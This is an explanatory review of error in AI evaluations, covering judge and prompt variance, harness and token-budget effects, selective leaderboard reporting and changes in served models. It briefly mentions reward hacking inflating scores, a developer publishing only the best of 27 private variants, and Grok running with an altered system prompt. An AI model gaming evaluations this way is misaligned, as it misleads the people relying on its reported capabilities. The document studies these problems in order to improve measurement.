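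The fall in coverage on Chatbot Arena comes from the same preprint. Three judge models with five prompts scored 4,676 of the site's matches between two models, and Messing calculated ordinary 95% intervals from one judge and one prompt at a time. With 100 matches, these intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, but with 2,000 matches they did so only 78% of the time. Intervals that accounted for variation across judges and prompts kept their coverage at 95% or above. The "true value" here is the average over the same three judges and five prompts, so the experiment shows how well one judge represents the panel but not how well the panel represents people.

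Messing checked that separately against the human votes. When the judges scored answers from 1 to 5, averaging over judges and prompts raised agreement with the voters from 67.0% to 72.5%. When the judges picked the better answer, agreement rose from 68.3% to 69.6%. Even with averaging, the panel disagreed with the voter in more than a quarter of the matches that had a winner. Some of that disagreement must come from the voters, who differ among themselves.

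Messing reanalysed 22,198 Terminal-Bench 2.0 runs by 17 models under six harnesses. The leaderboard's published intervals reflect only variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks, and they separate four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. Once the intervals also allow for the choice of tasks and harness, they overlap for all 16 pairs. The interaction between model and harness has a standard deviation of 3.5 points. When two models are tested with a single harness, this interaction alone gives the difference between their scores a standard deviation of 4.9 points. The difference would have to exceed about 9.7 points to make it clear that the higher-scoring model would also lead on average across harnesses.

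Messing is a contractor for MLCommons, which paid Messing's salary for this work. New York University's Center for Social Media, AI, and Politics also funded it. Messing has financial interests in Nvidia, Alphabet, Microsoft and Taiwan Semiconductor, and has accepted a position at Google DeepMind. The advice to average over judges favours the design of AILuminate's first version, which used several judges, but MLCommons has since replaced them with an evaluator it trained itself.

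### Fixed benchmarks and wider claims

Terminal-Bench's published intervals are wide enough for the claim that one model beats another on its 89 tasks with this harness, but too narrow for a claim about command-line work in general. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), formalizes this distinction. It defines *benchmark accuracy* as performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, and *generalized accuracy* as performance on all the similar questions that the benchmark might have contained. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

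The report tests 22 models on three benchmarks and analyses the results with generalized linear mixed models, which resemble the sum above but suit answers that are either right or wrong. They split the variance into a part between questions and a part within questions, where a model answers the same question differently from one run to the next. NIST's announcement, *New Report*, gives an example from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. A set of models averaged about 83% both on questions about simple tables and on questions about whether an argument is logically valid. Their answers to any one table question were more consistent than their answers to any one logic question, but the table questions varied more in difficulty.

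To estimate generalized accuracy on table questions, an evaluator should therefore write more of them, whereas repeated runs help more with the logic questions. If the prompt or harness never changes, its effect does not appear in either part of the variance, so even the wider intervals for generalized accuracy do not cover that choice.

### How much the prompt matters

Messing's small shares for prompts contrast with earlier research that the preprint cites. Sclar and colleagues (2024) found that formatting choices alone could produce a 76-point spread in accuracy. Alzahrani and colleagues (2024) found that minor changes to the order of the answer options moved models by up to eight places in an MMLU ranking. Improvements in models probably explain part of the difference. Epoch AI found no significant effect of the prompt in its tests on GPQA-Diamond. It remarks that prompts usually matter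 little for modern reasoning models on such simple benchmarks, though they once mattered more and can still have a large effect on agents.

Newer models cannot be the whole explanation. Romanou and colleagues (2026), whom Messing also cites, attribute nearly half the variance in performance to changes in the input that preserve its meaning. Such changes can alter the question itself, whereas Messing's prompt variants had to keep the same question, task, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method so that they all measured the same thing.

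One of the five prompts Messing wrote for MMLU failed that requirement. It left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off before they reached an answer. Messing excluded the prompt. Including it and scoring the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance from 2.7% to 70%. If the other components stayed the same, the prompt terms would be about 84 times as large and the standard error of the average about 1.8 times as large.

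The exclusion is reasonable, because an evaluator who read a few of the responses would notice the fault and correct the prompt. But similar faults get into real evaluations, as the truncated answers from some of Epoch AI's providers show. Using only the four sound prompts estimates the error of an evaluation in which nobody made this mistake, while using all five estimates the error when one prompt in five is broken. Neither assumption comes from data on how often evaluators write broken prompts. The calculated total therefore depends heavily on the earlier choice of which variants to include.

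Generalizability theory also treats prompt effects as scatter that averages out. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, a paper that calls for explicit theories of what benchmarks measure, argue that this is often wrong for AI systems. In a simplified form of their model, the score on question $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\theta_i+s(x_i)+\varepsilon_i,$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability on the question, $x_i$ is the wording, $s(x_i)$ is the shift that the wording causes, and $\varepsilon_i$ is random error. The shifts cancel over many questions only if the wordings are independent draws from all the natural ways to ask, and if the average shift over those ways is zero. Benchmark authors usually write one wording per question, and the same people or the same procedure produce all of them. A model that copes badly with their style will lose points throughout the benchmark, and further questions in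 that style will repeat the error.

Testing several paraphrases of each question reduces the problem, but nobody knows the full range of natural wordings, so the paraphrases may be biased too. Messing's prompt component measures how much the tested prompts differ from one another. If all of them are clearer than what users type, the component does not include that shared bias.

### Disagreement between judges

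*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) had five models answer the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, ten times each, and then had the same five models judge all the answers. With one answer per question, three different models came first depending on the judge. Qwen 2.5 7B, which the five judges together ranked last, tied for first when it was the judge.

Their remedy is to shuffle the questions and assign them to the judges in turn, which needs no more judge calls than using a single judge. Each judge scores an equal share, so the differences in leniency cancel in the average. Zhu and colleagues compared this rotation with other methods, allowing each five judge calls per question. A single judge ranked a different model first than the full panel did in 51% of simulations, compared with 27% when all five judges scored every answer and 20% with the rotation. The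 rotation did better than having all five judges score every answer because it used the same number of calls to score five answers to each question instead of one.

Leniency towards all models alike cancels in a comparison, so the harmful part there is the interaction between model and judge, such as a judge's preference for its own answers. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, a single-author preprint based on 350,000 judgements, works out the consequences. The measure of reliability is the share of the variance in models' average scores that reflects real differences between the models. With one judge and an unlimited number of items, it approaches

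$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_{sj}^2},$$

where $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance between models and $\sigma_{sj}^2$ is the variance of the model-by-judge interaction. More items cannot push reliability past this ceiling.

The ceiling depends on Anand's choice of judges, much as Messing's result depends on the choice of prompts. For MT-Bench, the ceiling is 0.60 with a panel of nine judges, including a deliberately weak one and an outdated one, and 0.80 with the six current judges. The scoring method matters about as much. On matched material, replacing a generic 0-to-5 scale with MT-Bench's own instructions, scale and reference answers raised the ceiling from 0.62 to 0.80.

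When the judges chose the better of two answers instead of giving marks, the ceiling rose to 0.99, although this test covered only 11 systems. Pairwise judging also introduced a bias toward the first answer, with a system winning 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. This advantage is larger than the median improvement of 7.0 points in 53 published comparisons of win rates. Running every comparison in both orders corrects for the average advantage.

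Anand also compared published claims with the smallest difference that a test can reliably detect. For MT-Bench with its usual 80 questions and one judge, this threshold was 0.54 points on a 0-to-5 scale. All 17 published MT-Bench improvements that Anand could recover were smaller than that, with a median of 0.17. The threshold is probably somewhat too high for those papers, because it comes from the nine-judge panel and the generic scale.

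A fault in the set-up nearly hid one of the components. The software that passed requests to the judges had stored earlier replies, and it returned a copy for 99.8% of the repeats. The judges would have appeared perfectly consistent if Anand had not checked the response identifiers.

### Safety scores across harnesses

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested every combination of six models, four safety benchmarks and four ways of running the model, and analysed 60,112 scored answers. The benchmarks cover social bias, truthfulness, refusals and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user's opinions). One way of running the model was to call it directly. The others were a loop with simple tools, a harness in which a second copy of the model criticised the first answer, and a "map-reduce" harness that split each question into parts, sent them to separate calls and combined the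 results.

The tool loop and the critic each changed the pooled safety rate by less than two points. Map-reduce lowered it from 75.9% to 68.6%. Some of this drop may come from the measurement rather than the models' behavior, because splitting a multiple-choice question usually removed the answer options from the parts. In a separate test on matched questions, changing from multiple-choice to open answers moved safety scores by about 5 to 20 points. That change also replaced an answer key with a judge model, so the test does not separate the effect of format from that of scoring.

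The averages also conceal large interactions with the choice of model. On sycophancy, map-reduce changed the average score by only 0.4 points, but Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points lower and Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher. Gringras built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, but map-reduce still lowered the pooled rate by 5.6 points when that model was excluded.

Gringras then used generalizability theory to estimate how reliably one combined safety score would rank the models. The estimated reliability was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.88. The interval is so wide partly because only five models had complete data, which is too few to show whether a combined score is useless or quite good, even with tens of thousands of answers.

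### Why the variance shares disagree

Much of the apparent disagreement between these studies about where most of the error comes from arises because their percentages are shares of different totals.

| Study and data | Reported share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Messing, AILuminate | Judges, 43.8% | Variance of an average over 141 items and three judges |
| Messing, MMLU | Questions, about 80% | Variance of an average over 200 questions and three models |
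| Zhu and colleagues, MT-Bench | Judges, over 94% | Variance of an average over 80 questions with one judge |
| Anand, MT-Bench | Models under test, 4.5% | Variance of single scores |
| Gringras, four safety benchmarks | Benchmark, 15.1%; harness, 0.5% | Variance of single safe-or-unsafe outcomes |

For GPT-5.2, Zhu and colleagues divide the variance of a single score into four components: 0.634 for the question, 0.076 for the repeat, 0.339 for the judge and 0.564 for the rest. The judge's share is 21%. Averaging over 80 questions with one judge divides the other three components by 80 but leaves the judge's unchanged, which raises its share to 96%.

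The same arithmetic explains why a harness can lower safety by seven points and still account for only 0.5% of the variance in Gringras's data. The average rates for the four configurations (75.9%, 75.1%, 75.0% and 68.6%) have a variance of about 9 squared points, while a single outcome that is safe 74% of the time has a variance of about 1,900, so almost any cause looks negligible by comparison. But averaging 2,500 outcomes reduces the sampling variance to about 0.8 squared points, which makes the harness by far the larger source of error. A choice that explains little of the variance in single outcomes can therefore still have a large effect on the error in an average.

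Other disagreements between the studies are real. Differences between questions are the main source of error on MMLU, which has an answer key and so no judge error, while judges can disagree widely about borderline safety ratings. The studies also define the truth differently. Zhu and colleagues define it as the average of their five judges, so their judge term reaches zero when all five take part. In Messing's projection, three judges reduce the term only to a third, because the intervals allow for judges outside the panel.

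For these reasons, shares from one study are a poor guide to the error in another evaluation. The components themselves, in squared points, are more useful because a reader can put them into the projection formula with a different number of items or judges. They still apply only to similar tasks and to the kinds of prompts and judges in the pilot.

### Selective reporting

Scatter becomes bias when someone runs several versions of a test and reports only the best result. If a developer tries $K$ equally good variants and the test adds independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected gain is

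$$\mathrm{E}[\max(Z_1,\dots,Z_K)]\cdot\sigma,$$

where each $Z$ is a draw from the standard normal distribution. The first factor is 0.56 for two attempts, 1.5 for ten and 2.0 for 27. With noise of two points, the best of 27 attempts will therefore look about four points better than it is. The gain grows slowly with the number of attempts but in direct proportion to the noise, so an evaluator who can't prevent repeated attempts can still make them less rewarding. If the variants differ in real ability, part of the gain is real.

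Singh and colleagues (2025) documented 27 private Llama 4 variants on Chatbot Arena before the model's launch, with only the top scorer published. Messing estimated how much this practice could raise a model's rating on Elo, a scale borrowed from chess. The expected gain is 45 points with human voters. Replacing them with one judge model and one prompt raises it to 56 points, enough to make one of two equal models appear to win 58% of the time. Averaging over three judges and five prompts reduces the gain to 32 points.

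Those estimates apply to the 4,676 matches in the data, a median of 163 per model. At the vote counts models typically have at launch on the live site, Messing projects a gain of 10 points with human voters, 41 with a single judge and prompt, and 7 with the averaged panel. More votes reduce the noise from voters and matches but not the noise from the choice of judge and prompt.

Singh and colleagues also found that access to data from Chatbot Arena improved performance on Arena-style questions by up to 112%, without similar gains on other benchmarks. Averaging does not remove this advantage, because a model trained on such data really does score higher on the site and the difference is not noise. The error is to treat the score as evidence of general ability.

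Researchers who use language models to label their data can select results in the same way. Baumann and colleagues (2025), whom Messing cites, reran labelling tasks with different models and prompts. Even state-of-the-art models produced labels that led to wrong conclusions for 31% of the hypotheses tested. A dishonest researcher could have reversed the direction of 68% of the statistically significant effects by searching for a suitable configuration.

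### Errors that every run shares

All these designs estimate error from differences between runs, so they miss any error that all runs share. If every judge accepts answers that sound right but are wrong, and this raises every score by five points, the estimate of $\mu$ rises by five points and no variance component changes. Zhu and colleagues say that their own method removes differences between judges but leaves any bias that the whole panel shares. Messing likewise describes Total Evaluation Error as a measure of reliability. The framework does not show whether the judges are correct or whether the items cover the subject, so a test of toxic language that omits coded hate speech will give estimates that are precise but incomplete.

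Gringras tested three commonly used agent frameworks. In one comparison, two frameworks differed by 48 points, partly because the scoring program sometimes read the pronoun "I" as a choice of answer option I. Correcting the program reduced the gap to 15 points. A crossed analysis would have detected the original gap but attributed it to the frameworks.

The other fault affected every run. The program that loaded the questions for the social-bias benchmark left out the answer options, so no model could choose "unknown", which is often the safe response to an ambiguous question. None of the four models ever chose it under any of the three frameworks, and this looked like strong evidence that agent frameworks make models more biased. All twelve combinations gave the same result, so a variance analysis would have found no error. Gringras discovered the fault by reading the exact text the models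 had received.

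## Experiments on harness, tools and computing budget

A weak harness, such as one that keeps losing the agent's notes, is another error that every run can share. To detect it, an evaluator has to build a better harness and see whether the score rises.

For a claim about the best a model can do, this error always has the same direction. Let $m(h)$ be the model's average score with set-up $h$, leaving aside luck, cheating and contamination. The claim concerns the highest average that any set-up within a capable user's means could produce:

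$$\theta=\max_h m(h),\qquad\text{so}\qquad m(h)-\theta\le 0\ \text{ for every } h.$$

Averaging over harnesses doesn't correct for weak ones, because no harness can exceed the maximum score that the best one reaches. If three harnesses fall 4, 8 and 12 points short of the best one, their average is 8 points short, and the average of a hundred harnesses of the same quality would be too. Averaging over judges helps because some are too lenient and others too strict, so their errors partly cancel. For harnesses, the evaluator should instead take the one with the highest score and rerun it on new tasks, since luck usually inflates the highest of several noisy scores.

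The total error can still be positive because of reward hacking, contamination, or a set-up that gives the model help the target claim does not allow, such as telling it whether each answer is right.

### Changing the harness

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 Python programming problems from real software projects. Epoch AI reports that switching the harness changes scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the harness, execution environments and token limits for its own runs of the benchmark. Scores improved significantly, according to the change log in its *SWE-bench Verified*, so the earlier scores had understated what those models could do.

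A more elaborate harness does not always help. METR (2026) compared two commercial coding products with its own general-purpose harnesses, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop in which the agent acts, sees the result and acts again. Triframe generates several possible actions at each step, has the model rate them and carries out the one rated highest. METR measured the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 with Claude Code and with ReAct, and that of GPT-5 with Codex and with Triframe. When it resampled the results many times, Claude Code outperformed ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex outperformed Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant.

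METR's transcripts suggest why the products did no better. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering more help, though there was no user. Both products are mainly for interactive work, in which a person checks on the agent, whereas METR's agents work alone. METR's wrappers for the products were also still rough, and METR expects that minor changes could improve performance moderately. The result doesn't contradict Epoch AI's, because Epoch AI reports the largest differences it saw, and METR's own harnesses may already have been good.

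The effects are much larger on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. The agent has to work out the rules, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI retained the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with a summary (*compaction*). GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI made the changes one after the other but gives a score only for both together, so the figures do not show how much each contributed.

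Compaction also helps outside puzzle games. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better with it than without it on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent attacks over many steps.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) gives the results of a fuller experiment by the benchmark's maintainers. They ran the model at six levels of reasoning effort, both with their Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep, and with a "Provider Adapter" harness, which retains the reasoning and uses compaction:

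| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost | Provider Adapter: score | Provider Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

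The model scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. Reasoning effort is also a poor measure of budget here, since the runs at maximum effort were the cheapest with either harness.

### Changing the budget

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) raised the budget on one of its cyber ranges from 10 million to 100 million tokens. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the largest budget, as OpenAI notes in its May 2026 playbook.

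McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested how far this holds elsewhere. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, with five attempts at each task, the same simple harness throughout and much larger budgets than usual. In half of the runs the model learned whether each submission was correct, and in the other half it learned only that its answer had been saved. The average gains over the usual published budget, or over the top of its range, were as follows:

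| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget tested (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
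| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Budget still matters on the programming benchmarks, despite the small gains there. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that performance on these two benchmarks rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. Most of that gain comes below the largest budgets in common use, so an evaluator who stops at 1 million tokens misses it. The FrontierMath figure is imprecise because it rests on only twelve problems and varied widely between models.

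McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of up to 999 submissions was correct, even when the model had no way of knowing which one. When they scored only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. Crediting any correct submission suits a claim about a user who can easily check answers, for instance by running a program, but it overstates what the model can do for a patient who asks one medical question.

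Token budgets also affect time horizons. AISI finds that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which determine how long a horizon the test can show. For the best current models on AISI's narrow cyber tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthens the estimated horizon (the length of task a model completes 80% of the time) from about 2 hours to about 14. AISI says elsewhere that the longest task in the set takes 12 hours, so the 14-hour estimate probably relies on extending the fitted curve beyond the data.

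The token budget also changes the apparent rate of progress. Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, and among models from the past year, the trend in horizons is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A test that gives every model the same low budget can therefore understate how fast models are improving.

### Reading a curve of score against budget

An evaluator can draw the whole curve of success rate against token budget from runs at a single large budget. For each successful run, the evaluator records how many tokens the agent had used when it succeeded, and counts the run as a failure at any smaller budget. If the agent knows its budget, this method may underestimate success at small budgets, because an agent with fewer tokens might have hurried and submitted an answer sooner.

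Since a score that is still rising at the largest budget is only a lower bound, evaluators need a way to decide whether a curve has flattened. McFadyen and colleagues calculate its slope over the last doubling of the budget:

$$g=\frac{y(B)-y(B/2)}{\log_{10}2},$$

where $y(B)$ is the score at the largest budget $B$. The result is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and they treat the curve as flat if it is below 1. This means that the last doubling added less than 0.3 points.

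By this test, all six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens, and all ten models with data were still improving on AISI's narrow cyber tasks. HealthBench scores had flattened for every model within the usual budget.

The test is very sensitive when there are few tasks. Each FrontierMath curve comes from 60 runs (twelve problems with five attempts each), so one extra success in the last doubling adds 1.7 points. That gives a slope of 5.5, which means a single lucky run can turn a flat curve into a rising one. With 500 runs, as on SWE-Bench Pro, it takes two lucky runs.

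A flat curve describes a model's performance with one harness, so it doesn't prove that the model has reached its limit. On ARC-AGI-3, where the variable is reasoning effort rather than tokens, each step from medium to maximum effort with the Standard harness added less than the one before: 16.2 points, then 4.5, then 3.4. From these figures alone, a reader might have put the model's limit somewhere in the sixties, but it scored 99.9% with the other harness. Elicitation experiments compare only the set-ups that somebody has tried, so they don't measure how far the best of those falls short of the best possible one.

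Extrapolating a rising curve requires further assumptions. Suppose a model solves 40% of tasks with 1 million tokens and 50% with 10 million. If the score rises linearly with the logarithm of the token budget, the model will solve 60% with 100 million. This assumes that many of the remaining failures are due to a lack of tokens, that the harness still works in runs ten times as long, and that the unsolved tasks vary in the tokens they need much as the earlier ones did. The linear trend cannot continue beyond 1 trillion tokens, where the score would reach 100%.

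How runs end gives some evidence about the first of these assumptions. In McFadyen and colleagues' experiment, a run stopped when the model had given essentially the same answer three times in a row. Without feedback, 92% of runs on SWE-Bench Pro and 94% on FrontierMath ended this way, and very few ran out of tokens. Raising the token limit alone would do little for these runs, though a harness that pushed the model to try another approach might help. On Terminal-Bench, 34% of runs used up their tokens, so extrapolation is more plausible there. AISI is working on ways to forecast results at large budgets from runs with smaller ones, but still lists this as an open question.

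For some claims, the cost of a success matters more than the highest success rate a model can reach. If an attack succeeds in 5% of attempts and each attempt costs $20, one success costs $400 on average, which many attackers could afford. OpenAI recommends that evaluators report this expected cost per success alongside the success rate.

### Memory and other hardware limits

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) compares six resource configurations of Terminal-Bench 2.0, using the same model, harness and tasks. The strictest configuration stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources, and the most generous had no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with the strictest limits.

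The gain came mainly from letting agents use methods that need a lot of memory, rather than from preventing crashes. When Anthropic allowed three times the recommended resources, infrastructure failures fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, but the success rate hardly changed, because most of the agents that had crashed were not on course to solve the task anyway. Raising the limit further reduced infrastructure failures by only another 1.6 points but increased the success rate by almost 4 points. A memory limit also affects models differently, depending on how they tend to work. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large set of software packages, which under a tight limit uses up the memory before they have written any code. Other models write the mathematics themselves and need far less memory.

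The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where the tasks need less memory. Across 227 problems with ten attempts each, providing five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard differences of less than 3 points unless the configurations are known to match. It tested mainly its own models and has not rigorously checked whether others respond the same way.

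Anthropic recommends setting the hard limit well above the guaranteed allocation, at a level where crashes are rare but scores have not yet started to rise. Terminal-Bench 4.0 uses this method and has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0. The method removes most accidental failures, but a claim about the best a model can do may still need a test without the limit.

### Why the separate effects do not add up

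These experiments mostly change one thing at a time, and it is tempting to add up the results. Suppose a model has the following success rates with two harnesses and two budgets:

| | Small budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
| Simple harness | 40% | 42% |
| Harness with compaction | 44% | 60% |

An evaluator who starts with the simple harness and the small budget finds that compaction adds 4 points and that the larger budget adds 2. Adding these effects gives 46%, but the model scores 60% with both. The difference is the interaction:

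$$I=60-44-42+40=14\text{ points}.$$

A long run is useful only if the agent can remember what it has done, and memory matters little in a short run.

Starting from the better set-up leads to the opposite mistake. Removing compaction lowers the score by 18 points and reducing the budget lowers it by 16. Adding these losses would predict a score of 26% when both changes are made, but the model actually scores 40%. The harness's share of the 20-point improvement also depends on the order of the changes. It is 4 points if the evaluator changes the harness first and 18 if the evaluator changes the budget first.

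In the ARC-AGI-3 results, going from no reasoning effort to maximum effort raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 27.5 points with the Standard harness but by only 1.9 with the Provider Adapter, where the score was already close to the maximum. From the baseline of 35.2% with the Standard harness and no reasoning effort, maximum effort alone adds 27.5 points and the Provider Adapter alone adds 61.5. Adding both effects to the baseline gives an impossible score of 124.2%.

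Some of this interaction comes from the percentage scale. If we treat the scores as success rates, maximum effort multiplied the odds of success by 3.1 with the Standard harness and by 2.4 with the Provider Adapter, which is not a large difference. But going from low to maximum effort multiplied the odds by 7.9 and 1.4 respectively, so converting to odds does not remove all of the interaction.

McFadyen and colleagues measured an interaction between computing budget and feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when the model received feedback on whether each submission was correct, and 8.3 points when it did not.

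They also compared spending a fixed number of tokens on one long attempt with splitting them between ten short ones, counting the task as solved if any attempt succeeded. Which was better depended on the benchmark and the total number of tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting was better once the total exceeded about 219,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, it was worse until the total reached 9 to 10 million, because the short attempts ended before the model had made enough progress. An evaluator who tested only at 1 million tokens would therefore recommend splitting for Humanity's Last Exam but not for FrontierMath, while one who tested at 10 million would find at least a small benefit on both.

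### One harness for all models or one for each

Evaluators disagree about whether to give every model the same harness or tune the harness to each one. ARC Prize designed its Standard harness to be minimal and to favour no provider, so that differences in score reflect differences between models. ARC Prize also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve its games with this harness. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, takes a similar approach to programming tests and uses a plain command-line harness for all models. Epoch AI adds that evaluators who customise a harness for each model risk fitting it to the benchmark. A model whose developer puts more work into tuning the harness will also look better for that reason alone.

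OpenAI argues for testing models with the settings that its customers use. It trains its models to keep their reasoning as a conversation continues, so a harness that deletes this reasoning tests them under conditions they were not built for. The blog post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* similarly argues that METR's time horizons have understated what the best available systems can do since Claude Code and Codex appeared in May 2025. According to a correction later added to the post, METR tested Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and found no significant difference.

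Using the same harness for every model can favour some models over others. In preliminary measurements by METR, Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 did better with Triframe. Messing's analysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0 also found that the effect of a harness depends on the model.

OpenAI's experiment shows that the official harness lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score, but does not establish that it distorted the ranking, because OpenAI did not run the same test on its competitors' models. The harness may have lowered their scores as much. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3, compared with an official score of 30.16%. This claim needs independent confirmation.

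The worst outcome is a comparison that mixes the two approaches. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports of GPT-6 Astra's launch compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, and admits that TNW's own coverage did the same. The first figure came from the Provider Adapter and the second from the Standard harness. With the Standard harness for both, the gap is 55 points instead of 92.

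The better approach depends on the target claim. Reporting both costs more but avoids the choice. ARC Prize now reports both on its leaderboard, and Terminal-Bench lists each combination of model and harness separately, as Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* explains. Readers can place more trust in a ranking that stays the same across several harnesses.

### What evaluators now ask for

In March 2024, METR published guidelines that were an early attempt to standardise elicitation. Evaluators were to improve the agent on development tasks and then measure it on separate test tasks. METR divided failures into three types. *Spurious* failures, such as a crash or a refusal, have an easy general remedy, and evaluators should correct them even during the final test. *Real* failures, such as faulty technical reasoning, have no obvious remedy and should count if they remain after a serious attempt to fix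 them. *Tradeoffs* are failures whose remedy might cause trouble on other tasks, as when an agent checks its work so carefully that it runs out of tokens. At the end, evaluators were to declare that they knew of no easy way to improve performance dramatically. METR called these recommendations reasoned guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation.

An outsider would find it difficult to make such a declaration, because the developer usually knows more about how to get the best performance from its model. In a later report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR based its assessment partly on OpenAI's statements about elicitation and expected capabilities.

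Current guidance treats elicitation as an experiment that needs its own controls. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, made up of nine countries and the European Union, issued a best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It recommends dividing the test items into three separate sets: two to five items for exploring how the model behaves, 70% to 80% for tuning prompts and settings, and the remaining 20% to 30% for the final result only. Evaluators should record every setting they tried and why they rejected the ones they didn't use. Scoring must be the same for all models, but prompts may differ if the aim is to find each model's best performance.

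The split guards against a prompt that works well only on the items used to develop it, but it makes the final score less precise. Keeping a quarter of a 198-question benchmark for the final test leaves about 50 questions, which raises the standard error for a score near 77% from three percentage points to six. The document describes its percentages as a rule of thumb and says the number of items in each set matters more, so an evaluator with a small benchmark might do better to tune on a different one.

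The document doesn't cover tests of agents, although it says that many of its practices apply to them too. For agent tests, OpenAI asks evaluators to report the harness, tools, budget and number of attempts, and to explain why the set-up is a credible proxy for the capability they claim to measure. McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to report a curve of score against budget instead of a single number, and to compare generations of models over the same wide range of budgets.

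METR's 2024 guidelines also proposed checking directly for under-elicitation by having a second team try to raise the score significantly after the first has finished. A large improvement would prove that the first result was too low. If the second team fails, the first result is more credible, but only to the extent that the second team had the time, skill and access to find something better.

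## Observing how served models change and differ

An evaluator can choose the harness and the budget, but the model usually runs on another company's servers, and users may get something different from what the evaluator tested. The developer may put a new version behind an old name, tighten a safeguard, or change the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before the user's message). A provider may *quantize* the model, storing its weights (the numbers it computes with) less precisely to save memory and money. Serving software and hardware also affect the output, and both can fail. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with an altered system prompt. Grok's developer blamed rogue employees for two and a bad update for the third.

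### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

The best-known study of such changes, now mainly of historical interest, is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023). It compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. The researchers asked the models whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime and told them to think step by step. Half the numbers were prime and half were composite. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. Its March version wrote 638 characters per answer on average, while its June version wrote about four, only enough for a yes or no.

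An early version of the study went viral as proof that GPT-4 had got worse. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that this interpretation confused behaviour with capability. A model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, which is too expensive to repeat, but developers often fine-tune it afterwards, which can greatly change how it responds to a given prompt. The early version of the study had also tested the models only on primes. Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 composites and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". In their view, neither version could tell primes from composites, and only the default guess had changed.

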